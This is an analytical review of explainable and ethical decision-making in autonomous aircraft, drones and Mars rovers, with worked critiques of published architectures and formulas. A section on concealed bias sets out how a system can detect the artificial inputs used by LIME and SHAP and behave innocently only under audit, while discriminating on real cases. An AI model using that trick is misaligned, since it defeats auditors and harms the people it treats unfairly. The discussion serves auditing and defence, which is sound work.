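The agent lands on the road. It rejects the first field because people are there, and the second because it ties with the road at rank 4 and loses at rank 3. An overseer can read the rule and the comparison directly from the table, and these are the reasons the agent actually used.

The ranking by Dennis and colleagues depends only on whether a plan violates a concern, not on the probability or scale of the violation. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person therefore outweighs the near-certain destruction of a power line, even one that supplies a hospital. Landing among fifty people counts the same as landing near one.

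### What the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues also used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program, to prove a property of the agent's choices when another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent first turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft stays on a collision course. The agent then has three more plans: turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing.

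The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the agent might try these plans. In each case, if the agent's plan violated a concern, all the untried plans violated one at least as serious. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states. Dennis and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open how well it would scale.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the same model checker examines the code the agent will run, and does so before the mission, so checking doesn't slow the agent down. Engineers could also translate the proved properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic could compare them with what they had asked for.

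The proof assumes the planner labelled its plans correctly. In these tests the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand. In a later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner wrongly labels an occupied field as empty, the agent can land there without contradicting the proof.

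The prototype also assumes that its designers know every situation in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two situations overlap, their lists may not show which of two concerns is worse. Later researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Krishnendu Ghosh and Channing Smith that allows for changing surroundings and several agents, with an autonomous drone as the test case. Ghosh and Smith's 2025 paper, *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classifies actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden and uses model checking to examine the agent's decisions.

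Finally, the ranking may be wrong, and the 2016 paper's predecessor contains an accidental example. An unmanned aircraft loses its brakes on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight towards a manned aircraft. In the text, the manned aircraft has rank 4, the person 3, the lights 2 and the unmanned aircraft itself 1, and the agent turns left. The printed code has the same four ranks in reverse. Under the paper's definition, those ranks would send the unmanned aircraft straight into the manned one. This is probably a printing error, since the agent did turn left, but a proof that the agent obeys its ranking would succeed with either set of ranks.

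Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore separate proving that the software follows its ethical rules from checking that the rules are right. They describe a mistake of their own to show why approval by the people affected isn't enough. They programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Switching on the lights had a value of −1 because it uses electricity, and getting everyone to safety had a value of +10. When a fire broke out at night, the system would not evacuate people. They needed light to leave, so evacuating them meant using a bad consequence to achieve a good one, which the principle forbids.

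Each rule had looked reasonable, and the researchers who built the system couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher recommend testing the rules against scenarios with a known right answer. For the aircraft that is low on fuel, they added an empty field to the options and checked every combination of available sites. The agent landed on the road only when the empty field wasn't available. An overseer can understand a check like this without reading any logic, though it covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include.

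### Why an activity is missing from a rover's schedule

Spacecraft controllers often ask why a plan leaves something out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that answers this question for NASA's Perseverance rover. The rover's science planners submit a list of activities, each with a priority, permitted start times and requirements such as energy. The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves them afterwards. This saves computing time on the rover, where scheduling runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop, but an activity placed first can block one considered later.

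If an activity fails to get a place, Crosscheck looks for the reason in three steps:

1. It reruns the scheduler with shorter or longer parts of the priority list to find the placement that first made the activity impossible. Each run halves the range, so 64 candidates need about six runs.
2. It lists the times that would satisfy each of the activity's constraints and looks for constraints that can't hold together. It checks them singly, then in pairs, then in threes. In realistic plans the conflict has never involved more than three.
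3. If some times satisfy all of these constraints, it checks limits on the whole plan, including battery charge, peak power, sleep and the heating of instruments.

For example, the rover may have to start taking a picture between 10:00 and 11:00, but only after an arm movement that ends at 11:30. Crosscheck would report that the start time conflicts with the dependency. The planners could then allow a later picture or move the arm earlier. The 2020 version identified which constraints to change, but the planners had to work out how to change them.

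Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck lists the activities that used energy before a chosen time, starting with those that used the most. In one example, warming the rover's arm and its driving system accounted for over 90% of the energy on the list, so moving a few small activities would hardly have helped.

The list can also make the wrong activity look responsible, because it includes every activity since the start of the plan, even if the battery has been full since then. The rover has already replaced any energy used before the battery was last full, so those earlier activities can't have caused a later shortage. Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove them from the list. Crosscheck also reports only the earliest failure, so fixing one conflict may reveal another.

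In weekly test sessions, the science planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change. Agrawal and colleagues don't give a success rate. They report that new users needed training on terms such as "valid intervals", the times at which a constraint holds.

The rover now makes many of these decisions itself. *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), an abstract by Steve Chien for the International Astronautical Federation, reports that an onboard planner took control in October 2023 and had executed over 12,000 activities by December 2025. Controllers can't explain its choices from predicted timings alone. On an earlier rover mission, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted, and an activity that ends early can make room for one that the schedule made on Earth left out. For this reason, Agrawal and colleagues intended Crosscheck to analyse the rover's actual timings.

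Checking that a plan is safe does not explain why it was chosen. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to plan two drives on Mars totalling about 400 metres. R&D World reports that they tested every route in a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables before sending it to Mars. Such a test can show that a route is safe, but not why the tool chose it over another safe one.

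The same kind of tool could show a resident why the cargo aircraft in the earlier example crossed the edge of a town instead of taking a detour over farmland. It would force the planner to evaluate the detour and report what was wrong with it. If the planner scored routes only by time and fuel, the explanation would be that the detour took three minutes longer. This would accurately describe the planner's reasoning, but it would not mention the residents because the planner's scoring did not account for them.

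### Explanations that conceal bias

A faithful explanation can make a biased decision sound neutral. Suppose a planner chooses emergency landing sites to minimize the expected cost of property damage. It will tend to choose districts where property is cheap. "Lowest expected damage" is then the true reason for each landing, but it doesn't show the overseer that poorer residents bear most of the risk.

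Khan and Yairi expect SHAP and LIME to help engineers find the causes of unfair decisions, for instance by showing which inputs led a drone to fly over a crowded area. This may work when the engineers want to find the problem, but it is less reliable when an operator under investigation supplies the explanation, because the operator can design the model so that SHAP and LIME produce misleading explanations.

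*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a developer can hide a system's discrimination from LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining a model's decisions. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. The researchers trained a second model to recognise the artificial inputs. Their system decided real cases by a sensitive characteristic such as race, but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial input. The explanations therefore tended to highlight the input used by the harmless rule.

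A dishonest drone operator could do the same. Its planner could steer real flights away from a wealthy district but choose the shortest route whenever the inputs looked artificial, as when they combined a summer temperature with a winter wind. SHAP would then attribute the routes mainly to distance.

The operator could also leave the planner unchanged and pick reference flights that suit its case. Suppose the planner adds 30 penalty points to any route over the wealthy district and none to a route over the poorer one. For a flight over the poorer district, the SHAP score for "district" is zero minus the average penalty in the reference group. If half the reference flights cross the wealthy district, the score is −15. If only a tenth do, it is −3, and the district hardly seems to matter. If 90% of the operator's past flights had crossed the poorer district, it could get the lower figure without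 inventing any data.

An auditor can defend against both tricks by choosing the reference flights and running the explanation on the exact software from the aircraft. Counting where the aircraft flew is a stronger check, because a deceptive planner's bias has no effect unless it appears in real flights. But this check requires many flights, so it helps a regulator reviewing a fleet more than an investigator with a single accident.

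Olds, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI*, propose that an engineer test an explanation by recording which parts of a neural network were active during a decision, switching them off and running the decision again. If the decision doesn't change, those parts don't explain it. Olds and colleagues report no experiment. The test would have to use the original flight data, because a deceptive planner might detect an altered case and behave well.

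Another defence is to check the model's behaviour against a written requirement instead of asking for an explanation. *Formal Raising* describes recent work by Priya and Rao, who express ethical requirements in a logic that covers behaviour over time. They used automated theorem proving to test the approach on a loan-prediction system and on the rearrest predictor COMPAS.

A planner with a published ranking of ethical concerns, like the one Dennis and colleagues built, makes it harder for an operator to hide a bias, because anyone can read the ranking. The easiest way to cheat is then to mislabel the plans. If the operator's map marks a football pitch in a poor district as an empty field, the agent will choose to land there and report that no better option was available, which is correct according to the map.

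## Combining health and ethics alerts in one decision loop

The cargo aircraft with the failing fuel pump has two monitors, whose alerts can conflict. The health alert is a reason to land soon, because the pump may fail within 40 minutes. An ethics alert about flying over the town is a reason to take a longer route. Both alerts can be correct, but the aircraft can fly only one route. Arbitration is the procedure for selecting one action when alerts conflict.

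Khan and Yairi write that earlier research did not specify how to combine health and ethics alerts in one decision loop. Their architecture sends both to a single component, the event manager, which picks an action. Other modules then explain the choice and store it for people to review.

### From the sensors to the dashboard

The architecture has seven modules.

| Module | What it does | What it passes on |
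|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Collects physical readings, such as vibration and fuel level, and figures from the planner, such as its confidence and the cost of its path | Physical readings to the health module, planner figures to the ethics monitor |
| Health module | Looks for faults and forecasts failures | A status (OK, degraded or critical), the remaining useful life, and the mismatch between readings and model |
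| Ethics monitor | Checks the proposed action against hard rules, then scores the actions that pass | "Decision OK", "rule violation" or "bias anomaly" |
| Event manager | Arbitrates between alerts | One action |
| Explanation layer | Adds the most abnormal sensors to health alerts and SHAP or LIME scores to ethics alerts | An annotated record |
| Ledger | Stores the record in a blockchain, which makes later changes detectable | An audit trail |
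| Dashboard | Displays the audit trail | Forecasts for engineers, compliance reports for regulators |

The health module compares each measured reading with the one a physical model predicts and reports a fault if the difference is too large. It also uses a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of a part's condition with each noisy reading, to project when the part will reach its failure threshold. A neural network trained to reconstruct normal readings catches patterns that the physical model doesn't cover.

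Khan and Yairi use "integration" to mean shared data, one arbitration step and one log. The health and ethics modules still use separate algorithms, so an engineer could replace the pump model without changing the ethical rules.

The modules don't always pass on what the next one needs. A Kalman filter calculates how uncertain its estimate is, but the health module's listed output contains only a single figure for remaining life. On the cargo aircraft, the event manager would receive the five-hour estimate but not the 5% chance of failure within 40 minutes. The ethics monitor also needs more than the planner's figures, because it must have the aircraft's position to check a no-fly zone and the health forecast to enforce a limit on the probability of failure.

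The design serves auditors better than supervisors. The dashboard draws on the ledger and is intended for engineers, operators, regulators and ethics boards. Khan and Yairi list notifying a remote pilot as a possible response to an alert, but they don't describe what the pilot would see.

### How the event manager chooses

A table fixes the response to five common combinations of alerts:

| Health alert | Ethics alert | Response |
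|---|---|---|
| None | None | Continue the mission |
| Critical | None | Return to base or make a controlled emergency landing |
| None | Critical | Override the decision, for example by diverting around a no-fly zone |
| Critical | Critical | Put safety of life first, abort the mission, return to base and alert a human |
| Moderate | Moderate | Continue with a reduced mission and closer monitoring |

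If both alerts are critical, the event manager follows a priority order: safety of life, then legal compliance, preservation of the system, mission goals and efficiency. In less serious cases, it picks the action $a$ with the highest utility:

$$U(a) = \alpha\, S_{\text{phys}}(a) + \beta\, S_{\text{eth}}(a) - \gamma\, R_{\text{conflict}}(a).$$

$S_{\text{phys}}$ scores physical safety, $S_{\text{eth}}$ scores ethical compliance, and $R_{\text{conflict}}$ is a penalty for violating both at once. The designer sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

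This formula is closer to a template than a method. Khan and Yairi give every alert a severity between 0 and 1 but leave it out of the utility. They don't explain how to calculate the two scores, and they don't calculate the utility in any of their three cases.

The formula also has no term for the value of the mission. A healthy drone that stays parked is physically safer than one surveying a forest, and it breaks no rules, so parking scores higher. The table avoids this by telling a drone without alerts to continue, but the pseudocode applies the formula even when there are no alerts. A designer would have to add a term for mission value or offer the event manager only actions that continue the mission.

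Each kind of alert has three levels, which gives nine combinations, and the table covers five of them. The pseudocode handles the other four, but not always well. If the health alert is critical and the ethics alert is only moderate, it orders a safe return without checking the ethics alert. The cargo aircraft could then fly home over the town on the route that the ethics monitor had just flagged.

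The pseudocode also has a simpler fault. Its last line writes the decision to the ledger, but every branch returns an answer before reaching that line, so the software would record nothing. A programmer could easily fix this by saving the answer, logging it and then returning it. The record's contents would be harder to fix. Khan and Yairi want each record to include the chosen action's utility and the weights, but the software never calculates a utility when an alert is critical, so the records of the decisions that matter most to an investigator would lack one.

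Without a shared event manager, a drone's rules can conflict even when each is reasonable alone. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, describes how a returning drone plans a path around its no-fly zones. If it can't find one, it flies straight to its destination. A separate setting specifies what the drone does when it crosses a boundary, and one option is to terminate the flight. A drone returning because of a weak battery could therefore shut itself down at the edge of a no-fly zone. With an event manager, the designer would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

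### Passengers against bystanders

"Life first" can decide between people and cargo, but not between two groups of people. This is the difficulty in the landing case, where the failing electric aircraft can land in a suburban field, which is better for its passengers, or on a lake, which is much safer for people on the ground. Someone has to decide how much the safety of each group counts, and the ethics monitor's score expresses that decision as weights:

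$$U(a) = w_s\, S_{\text{passengers}}(a) + w_p\, S_{\text{public}}(a) - R(a).$$

$S_{\text{passengers}}$ is the passengers' chance of survival (0.90 in the field and 0.80 on the lake), $S_{\text{public}}$ is a public safety score between 0 and 1, and $R$ is a penalty for exposing bystanders to risk. Both weights are 0.5. The field has a public safety score of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.3, and the lake has a score of 0.95 and no penalty:

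$$U(\text{field}) = 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.50 - 0.3 = 0.40$$

$$U(\text{lake}) = 0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.95 - 0 = 0.875$$

Khan and Yairi give the field a score of 0.55, but their stated inputs produce 0.40. The general version of their formula multiplies the penalty by a weight, which the landing case leaves out. A weight of 0.5 would halve the penalty and give 0.55, so this is probably what they calculated. The lake scores higher either way, but an auditor could not reproduce the field's score from the stated inputs and would have to find out whether the record or the software was wrong.

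Because the score is a sum, we can read the reasons for the choice from its terms, without SHAP. Compared with the lake, the field gains 0.05 for passenger survival but loses 0.225 for public safety and another 0.30 through the penalty. Both losses represent the danger to the same bystanders, so the score includes that danger twice.

The double counting determines how much the weights matter. In the table below, the two weights always add up to 1.

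| Passenger weight | Lake | Field, no penalty | Field, penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 0.80 | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.520 |
| 0.85 | 0.823 | 0.840 | 0.540 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.600 |

Without the penalty, the field wins if

$$0.90w + 0.50(1-w) > 0.80w + 0.95(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

Without the penalty, a designer would have to give passenger safety about four and a half times the weight of public safety before the aircraft chose the field. With the penalty, the aircraft chooses the lake at every weight, even if the operator sets the public's weight to zero. People who had approved only the weights would therefore misunderstand what they had approved.

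The inputs are also uncertain. If public safety were one minus the chance of harming the public (about 30% at the field and almost zero at the lake), the scores would be 0.70 and 1. Without the penalty, the field would then score higher than the lake once the passenger weight passed 0.75. A 30% chance of harming someone should also exceed any realistic cap on public risk, so the ethics monitor would veto the field before scoring it. But if the lake's score of 0.95 means a 5% risk, the monitor would veto the lake too under a cap of 1 in 200.

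The score also doesn't account for how many people are at risk. Suppose landing in the field has a 30% chance of killing one bystander and landing on the lake endangers nobody outside the aircraft. With two passengers, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 at the field and 0.4 at the lake. With six, it is 0.9 at the field and 1.2 at the lake, but the lake still scores better.

Rules other than minimizing expected deaths are also defensible. Khan and Yairi point out that bystanders haven't consented to the risk, which is a reason to protect them more than passengers. A designer who accepts that reason can openly give bystanders a larger weight instead of counting the same danger twice.

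Regulators are unlikely to settle the weights for everyone. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) separates "hard ethics", the limits on what a system may do, from "soft ethics", the choices that remain within those limits. Several of these choices may be defensible, so regulation alone can't prescribe one. In the landing case, the cap on public risk is a matter of hard ethics, while the weight given to passengers is a matter of soft ethics.

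Weights can also have unintended effects. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) tests a planner for emergencies near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The planner gives weight to altitude, which helps it find a path through crowded airspace but also reduces the weight on risk from other aircraft as the planned path nears the runway. In one scenario, the planner underperformed as a result. An overseer comparing two routes would need to know that such a weight had changed during the descent.

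In the landing case, both alerts are critical, so under the event manager's table the aircraft should return to base and alert a human. Instead it flies to the lake, and the log contains no alert to anyone. Choosing the lake makes sense because an aircraft with a failing rotor and battery may not reach its base, and the table should probably specify "nearest acceptable landing site". The missing alert is more serious because it leaves the pilot out of a decision that lowers the passengers' chance of survival.

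### The wildfire drone

In the second case, a drone watches a wildfire about 70 kilometres from base while its fuel pump deteriorates. The planner maximises the value of the data, which keeps growing, so it never has a reason to leave. The health module models the probability that the pump has failed by time $t$ as

$$P_f(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant failure rate. The module issues a warning at 50% and a critical alert at 80%, when the ethics monitor sends the drone home. The log puts the warning at time 60, the override at 80 and a safe landing at 102, without giving a unit.

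These times don't fit the formula. The probability reaches 50% at $\ln 2/\lambda$ and 80% at $\ln 5/\lambda$, so the second time should be

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 2} \approx 2.32$$

times the first. If the warning came at time 60, the critical alert should have come at about 139. At time 80, the probability would be only 60%.

The constant failure rate is also the wrong model for a pump that wears out, because it implies that a working pump is as good as new, however long it has run. With the rate set to match the warning at time 60, the pump has a 22% chance of failing during the 22-unit trip home, whether the drone leaves at time 20 or time 80. The rising curve shows the risk since takeoff, and the drone has already survived most of that risk by the time of the override. Taken literally, a probability of 80% means four out of five such drones would have lost their pumps before the order to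 return, but Khan and Yairi present the override as ending the mission before a failure.

Engineers often describe wear with a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can rise with age:

$$P_f(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^k}.$$

With $k \approx 2.9$ and $\eta \approx 68$, this curve passes through 50% at time 60 and 80% at time 80, as in the log. On this curve, the override comes late. If the pump still worked at time 80, it would have an 81% chance of failing before the drone landed at time 102. If the drone left at the 50% warning instead and the trip took as long, the chance would still be about 65%.

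### A return rule that leaves time to get home

The printed rule for the wildfire drone orders a return if

$$\text{RUL}(t) < D_{\text{return}}(t).$$

The left side is a time, and the right side appears to be a distance. Converting the distance to flying time fixes the units, but the rule then has the same flaw as the ethics monitor's general return rule. Both trigger only when the part's remaining life is shorter than the trip, or at best when the two become equal. If the forecast of remaining life is a median, the drone has an even chance of reaching base when the two are equal.

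PX4 has an option that makes a more useful comparison, between the remaining battery time and the time needed to fly home. PX4's *RtlTimeEstimate (UORB message)* gives a safe estimate of the time needed as the flying time multiplied by a factor, plus a margin. If the battery will last longer than this, the drone goes home. Otherwise it goes to the closest rally point, a landing place set in advance, or home if no rally point is nearer. PX4 uses the comparison to choose a destination once a return has begun, but a designer could use the same quantities to decide when to begin.

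A corrected rule would order the return as soon as

$$L_{5\%}(t) \le k\,T_{\text{home}}(t) + m.$$

Here $L_{5\%}$ is a cautious estimate of the pump's remaining life, which it has a 95% chance of outlasting. $T_{\text{home}}$ is the flying time to base. The factor $k$ allows for headwinds, and the margin $m$ covers the landing and any delay before the next check. The estimate should assume that the drone flies home now, because circling over a fire may wear the pump at a different rate.

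Suppose base is 20 minutes away, $k$ is 1.25 and $m$ is 5 minutes. The drone should leave when the cautious estimate falls to 30 minutes. If that estimate is now 50 minutes and drops by a minute each minute, the drone can film for another 20 minutes. It could film for 70 minutes under the printed rule, using a median forecast of 90 minutes that falls at the same rate.

A sudden fault may cut the cautious estimate below the flying time before the rule can act. The drone should then apply the same test to nearer landing sites. If none passes, the ethics monitor must use the health forecast to weigh the chance of reaching each site against the danger to people along the way.

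Engineers can test a rule like this before anyone relies on it. In *Verification of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System for Small Electric Aircraft*, Hogge, Bole and colleagues strapped NASA's one-third-scale aerobatic aircraft to a platform and ran its batteries down 26 times. The aircraft's two-minute battery alarm sounded within its required window in 25 runs. This met the 90% target, though a system with a true success rate of 83% would do at least as well in about one of every 20 such 26-run tests.

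In some runs, the researchers switched on an extra electrical load that the software didn't initially account for. In the plotted example, the software overestimated the remaining flying time until it detected the load, about five minutes into the run. A return rule for the wildfire drone would need similar tests with unexpected strain on the pump. In later flight tests, Kulkarni and colleagues used a second alarm that sounded when the charge itself fell too low, so it would still work if the forecast was wrong.

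### Missing results

Khan and Yairi report in their abstract that, across Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a scenario many times with random variations, the combined system had fewer missed failures and ethical violations than a system with only one of the two monitors. They also report that the explanations remained "lightweight" and that the ledger added only "modest latency".

The rest of the paper contains no results for these claims. It doesn't give the number of simulated flights, the losses for each system, the size of an explanation or the time needed to produce one. It says the case studies measure the ledger's delay and capacity, but they report neither. Its only timing figures for ledgers come from other researchers. Khan and Yairi offer to share their simulations and code on request, so someone else could check the claims.

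Even a detailed comparison of this kind would prove little about the event manager. Suppose 100 flights contain a failure, another 100 contain an ethical violation, and each monitor catches 90% of its own kind. Either monitor alone would miss 10 events of its own kind and all 100 of the other, for a total of 110. Using both would reduce the misses to 20, even if the monitors never exchanged any data. To show that the event manager helps, the researchers would have to compare the combined system with the same two monitors working separately.

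They would also have to count false alarms, which the measure leaves out. A drone that turned back at every small vibration would miss few failures and commit few violations, but it would collect almost no wildfire data.

No pilot, engineer or regulator tested the system. Khan and Yairi hypothesize that SHAP and LIME explanations will improve people's understanding and trust. They suggest user studies to see whether people find their measures of trustworthiness useful, but they report none. The three cases are therefore worked examples, and the first two contain errors that a test with users might have exposed.

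Khan and Yairi acknowledge that running health forecasts, ethics checks and a blockchain program together could overload the onboard computer, that an oversensitive ethics monitor could interrupt good decisions, and that false health alarms could end missions that would have gone well. They also worry that an entry in the permanent log showing that the software considered an "unethical" option could create legal trouble if someone read it out of context. In the landing case, the log would contain such an entry for the field, even though the system should consider the field and reject it.

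### Faults that create dilemmas

The case for combining the monitors is that hardware faults often create the ethical problem. The electric aircraft wouldn't have to choose between its passengers and people on the ground if its rotor worked. Khan and Yairi argue that separate monitors can each miss part of such a situation. A health module may detect a failing sensor but not that the planner is compensating for it dangerously, and an ethics monitor may flag a route without identifying the failing part that led the planner to choose it.

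A fault can put bystanders in danger. On 2 August 2017, a Cessna 152 on a training flight lost engine power near Lisbon and landed on a beach. *Aviation Accident Summary CEN17WA382* records that the aircraft struck and killed two people, while the instructor and student were unhurt.

The *Accident Safety Investigation Final Report* (2018) from GPIAAF, Portugal's accident investigation office, describes an engine shutdown followed by a loss of control in flight. The news site Expatica quotes the investigators' finding that the instructor should have followed the basic emergency procedures instead of only trying to solve the engine problem. The accident is a good reason to start looking for a safe landing place as soon as a health alert arrives. However, it wasn't a simple choice between two groups of people, and it doesn't show that an ethics score would have changed the outcome.

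Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Rethinking System Health Management*, make a more general argument for joining health management to decisions. They claim that a forecast of remaining life means little for a vehicle under active control, because its future actions affect how long its parts last. One of their examples is a Moon rover with 1,100 watt-hours of charge that has to drive around a crater to a charging point:

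- The left route uses 1,200 watt-hours if the ground is difficult, which has a 40% chance, and 600 otherwise. The average is 840.
- The right route lets the rover see the ground ahead halfway along and take a detour if it is difficult. It uses 1,000 watt-hours with the detour and 600 without, each with a 50% chance. The average is 800.

A separate forecasting module treats the rover's choice at the halfway point as random, even though the rover will choose sensibly. It therefore calculates an average of 875 for the right route and sends the rover left. If the ground is difficult on both sides, the rover runs out of charge 100 watt-hours short, whereas on the right it would have arrived with 100 to spare.

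Another example shows the danger of responding to every health problem in a fixed way. A rover with a third of its charge follows a rule to recharge fully before moving. Charging uses four hours of sunlight, a science task then takes two hours longer than planned, and the rover has to make its last drive in the dark. Its battery runs out before it arrives. Without recharging, it would have arrived with 300 watt-hours left. The event manager's automatic return after a critical health alert carries the same kind of risk, because the event manager never compares returning with other actions.

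Balaban and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate their point, and they didn't test the approach on a vehicle. They go further than Khan and Yairi by proposing a single planner that would consider health, surroundings and mission together and choose the action with the highest expected utility. They write that the concepts of fault and failure become "somewhat superfluous" in such a planner. This may improve the decisions, but it removes the separate alerts that an overseer could use to understand them. The remote pilot of the cargo aircraft would see a new route without a health alert to explain it, and someone would have to work out afterwards how much the pump had mattered.

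Balaban and colleagues propose that a separate system, instead of this planner, handle emergencies, with the sole aim of keeping the vehicle intact, whatever happens to the mission. Its task is narrow enough for engineers to work out and verify its responses in advance, and it can act when the main planner is too slow. By that reasoning, the emergency system would handle the electric aircraft's landing instead of the combined loop. But a system that aims only to save the aircraft might choose the field, so its designers would still have to make it account for the people on the ground.

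## Combining them through ranked safety monitors or separate advisers

In Khan and Yairi's design, one event manager receives both health and ethics alerts and uses a table or a formula to choose an action. When safety monitors conflict, NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) gives control to the one guarding against the worst outcome. Runtime Advocates, from the University of Notre Dame, uses a language model to write advice from several points of view and leaves the choice to a person.

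### Run-time assurance

EVAA is a form of run-time assurance. Aviation software normally gets approval before it flies, based on documents and tests that account for what it might do. This is rarely practical for a planner that uses machine learning. Run-time assurance lets such a planner fly as long as simpler, verified software can take control from it.

The standards organisation ASTM sets out the parts of such a system in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), usually called F3269:

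- The complex function is the unverified software, such as a planner that uses machine learning.
- The input manager checks sensor data before the verified parts use it.
- The safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour and decides what should control the aircraft.
- The switch passes on commands from only one source at a time.
- The recovery function takes the aircraft to a safe state, for example by levelling the wings or landing.

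The planner can be opaque, but the other parts need the level of assurance that the planner's job would otherwise have required. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 design for control systems, which one of its designers later described as using simplicity to control complexity.

A monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. The 2017 edition of the standard allows for four delays:

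$$t_{\text{recovery}} = t_{\text{input}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{start}} + t_{\text{response}}.$$

A safety monitor should act early enough to allow for the time needed to process the sensor data, decide, start the recovery and complete it. For example, a drone flying towards a no-fly zone at 20 metres a second will travel 100 metres if the first three steps take one second in total and the turn takes four. The monitor should therefore act at least 100 metres from the boundary, plus a safety buffer. Khan and Yairi's return rule does not include this margin.

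The standard also requires every situation where the planner may operate to have a monitor that can detect the problem and a recovery that can deal with it. If either is missing, the designers have to add it or keep the planner out of that situation. This can prevent some ethical dilemmas before takeoff. For example, if an aircraft would have nowhere empty to land after an engine failure over a city centre, it has no acceptable recovery there and needs a different route. Because the designers set the limits, the rule works only if they count a crash among houses as unsafe.

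Designers must provide a clear priority rule for cases where several monitors raise alerts at once, but the standard doesn't prescribe one. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on this problem. They also credit work on EVAA with influencing the standard's requirements for systems with several monitors.

### EVAA's monitors and its Moral Compass

EVAA grew out of the F-16 system that takes control when a pilot is about to hit the ground. Mark Skoog led the work at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center. One early goal, which he described in *Traveler*, was to fly part of a mission without a radio link or a safety pilot.

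Each of EVAA's monitors handles one danger. The version Hook and Skoog presented in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, obstacles and airspace boundaries. Skoog explains in Aviation Week's podcast interview *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to supervise.

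Separate monitors can demand opposite turns, so a component called the Moral Compass chooses between them. Each monitor $m$ calculates $C_m$, the consequence of not getting control, and the highest one wins:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m C_m.$$

Once the danger has passed, the mission software gets control back.

The consequences depend on a set of "rules of behavior" that, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, put human safety above property and property above the mission. Suppose an unmanned aircraft in a valley meets a piloted light aircraft. Hitting the hillside would destroy the unmanned aircraft, but hitting the light aircraft could kill someone. The air-collision monitor therefore gets control, even if the only escape is into the hillside.

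Skoog stresses that these rankings come from a regulator or other authority, not from EVAA. They can vary along a route, so a delivery drone entering the airspace over Tulsa, for instance, could load the city's own rules on noise and privacy.

Choosing which monitor takes control doesn't by itself find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers. To choose a right turn that misses both the hillside and the light aircraft, the air-collision monitor needs information about the hillside. The plan for EVAA's second phase in Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* includes a list of non-viable manoeuvres ordered by consequence, apparently for this purpose. Neither set of slides explains how a monitor weighs the size of a harm against its probability.

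The Integrity Manager detects failures through three kinds of check. Components test themselves, the software checks whether independent readings agree, and another program monitors EVAA itself for signs of malfunction, such as a mission that has stopped making progress. If the aircraft can no longer continue safely, a separate switch can replace the mission plan with an emergency plan, such as a forced landing. The collision monitors stay active during the emergency and can still interrupt the landing to avoid another aircraft.

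These checks concern the aircraft's present condition. A pump that works now but has a 5% chance of failing within 40 minutes could pass all three, so EVAA would need another monitor to act on that forecast.

### Choosing where to come down

Skoog's plan gives EVAA a forced landing system, a "where-to-land" function and a map manager that holds terrain, ground features, risk and imagery. He doesn't explain how the software would compare two sites.

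NASA's *Safe2Ditch Technology* describes software for small drones that works out how much control a disabled drone still has and, without input from a pilot, steers it to the crash site with the least risk to people and property. As the drone approaches, the software uses a camera to check that the site is clear.

Strabala, Scherer and Arcot (2020), in *Contingency Landing Site Map Generation System*, a patent that came out of a NASA contract, give a complete formula. Every location gets three scores from 0 (best) to 1 (worst): $P$ for the likelihood that people are present, $D$ for damage to property and $V$ for damage to the aircraft. With the patent's example weights, the risk of landing there is

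$$R = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{V + 3D}{4} + \frac{2}{3}P = \frac{V}{12} + \frac{D}{4} + \frac{2P}{3}.$$

In the patent's land-cover examples, the scores can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the formula behaves almost like a strict ranking of people, property and aircraft. A people score of 0.5 adds a third to the risk, as much as the worst property and aircraft scores combined. An occupied site can therefore have the same risk as an empty one, but never a lower risk.

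The patent also allows continuous scores, and these change the result. A wood where the aircraft is sure to be wrecked but nobody is present has a risk of 0.083, while a smooth field with a people score of 0.1 has a risk of 0.067. The aircraft therefore lands in the field, which puts people in some danger to save the aircraft. The weights are the same as before, but a regulator who approved them after seeing only the coarse scores would not have expected this.

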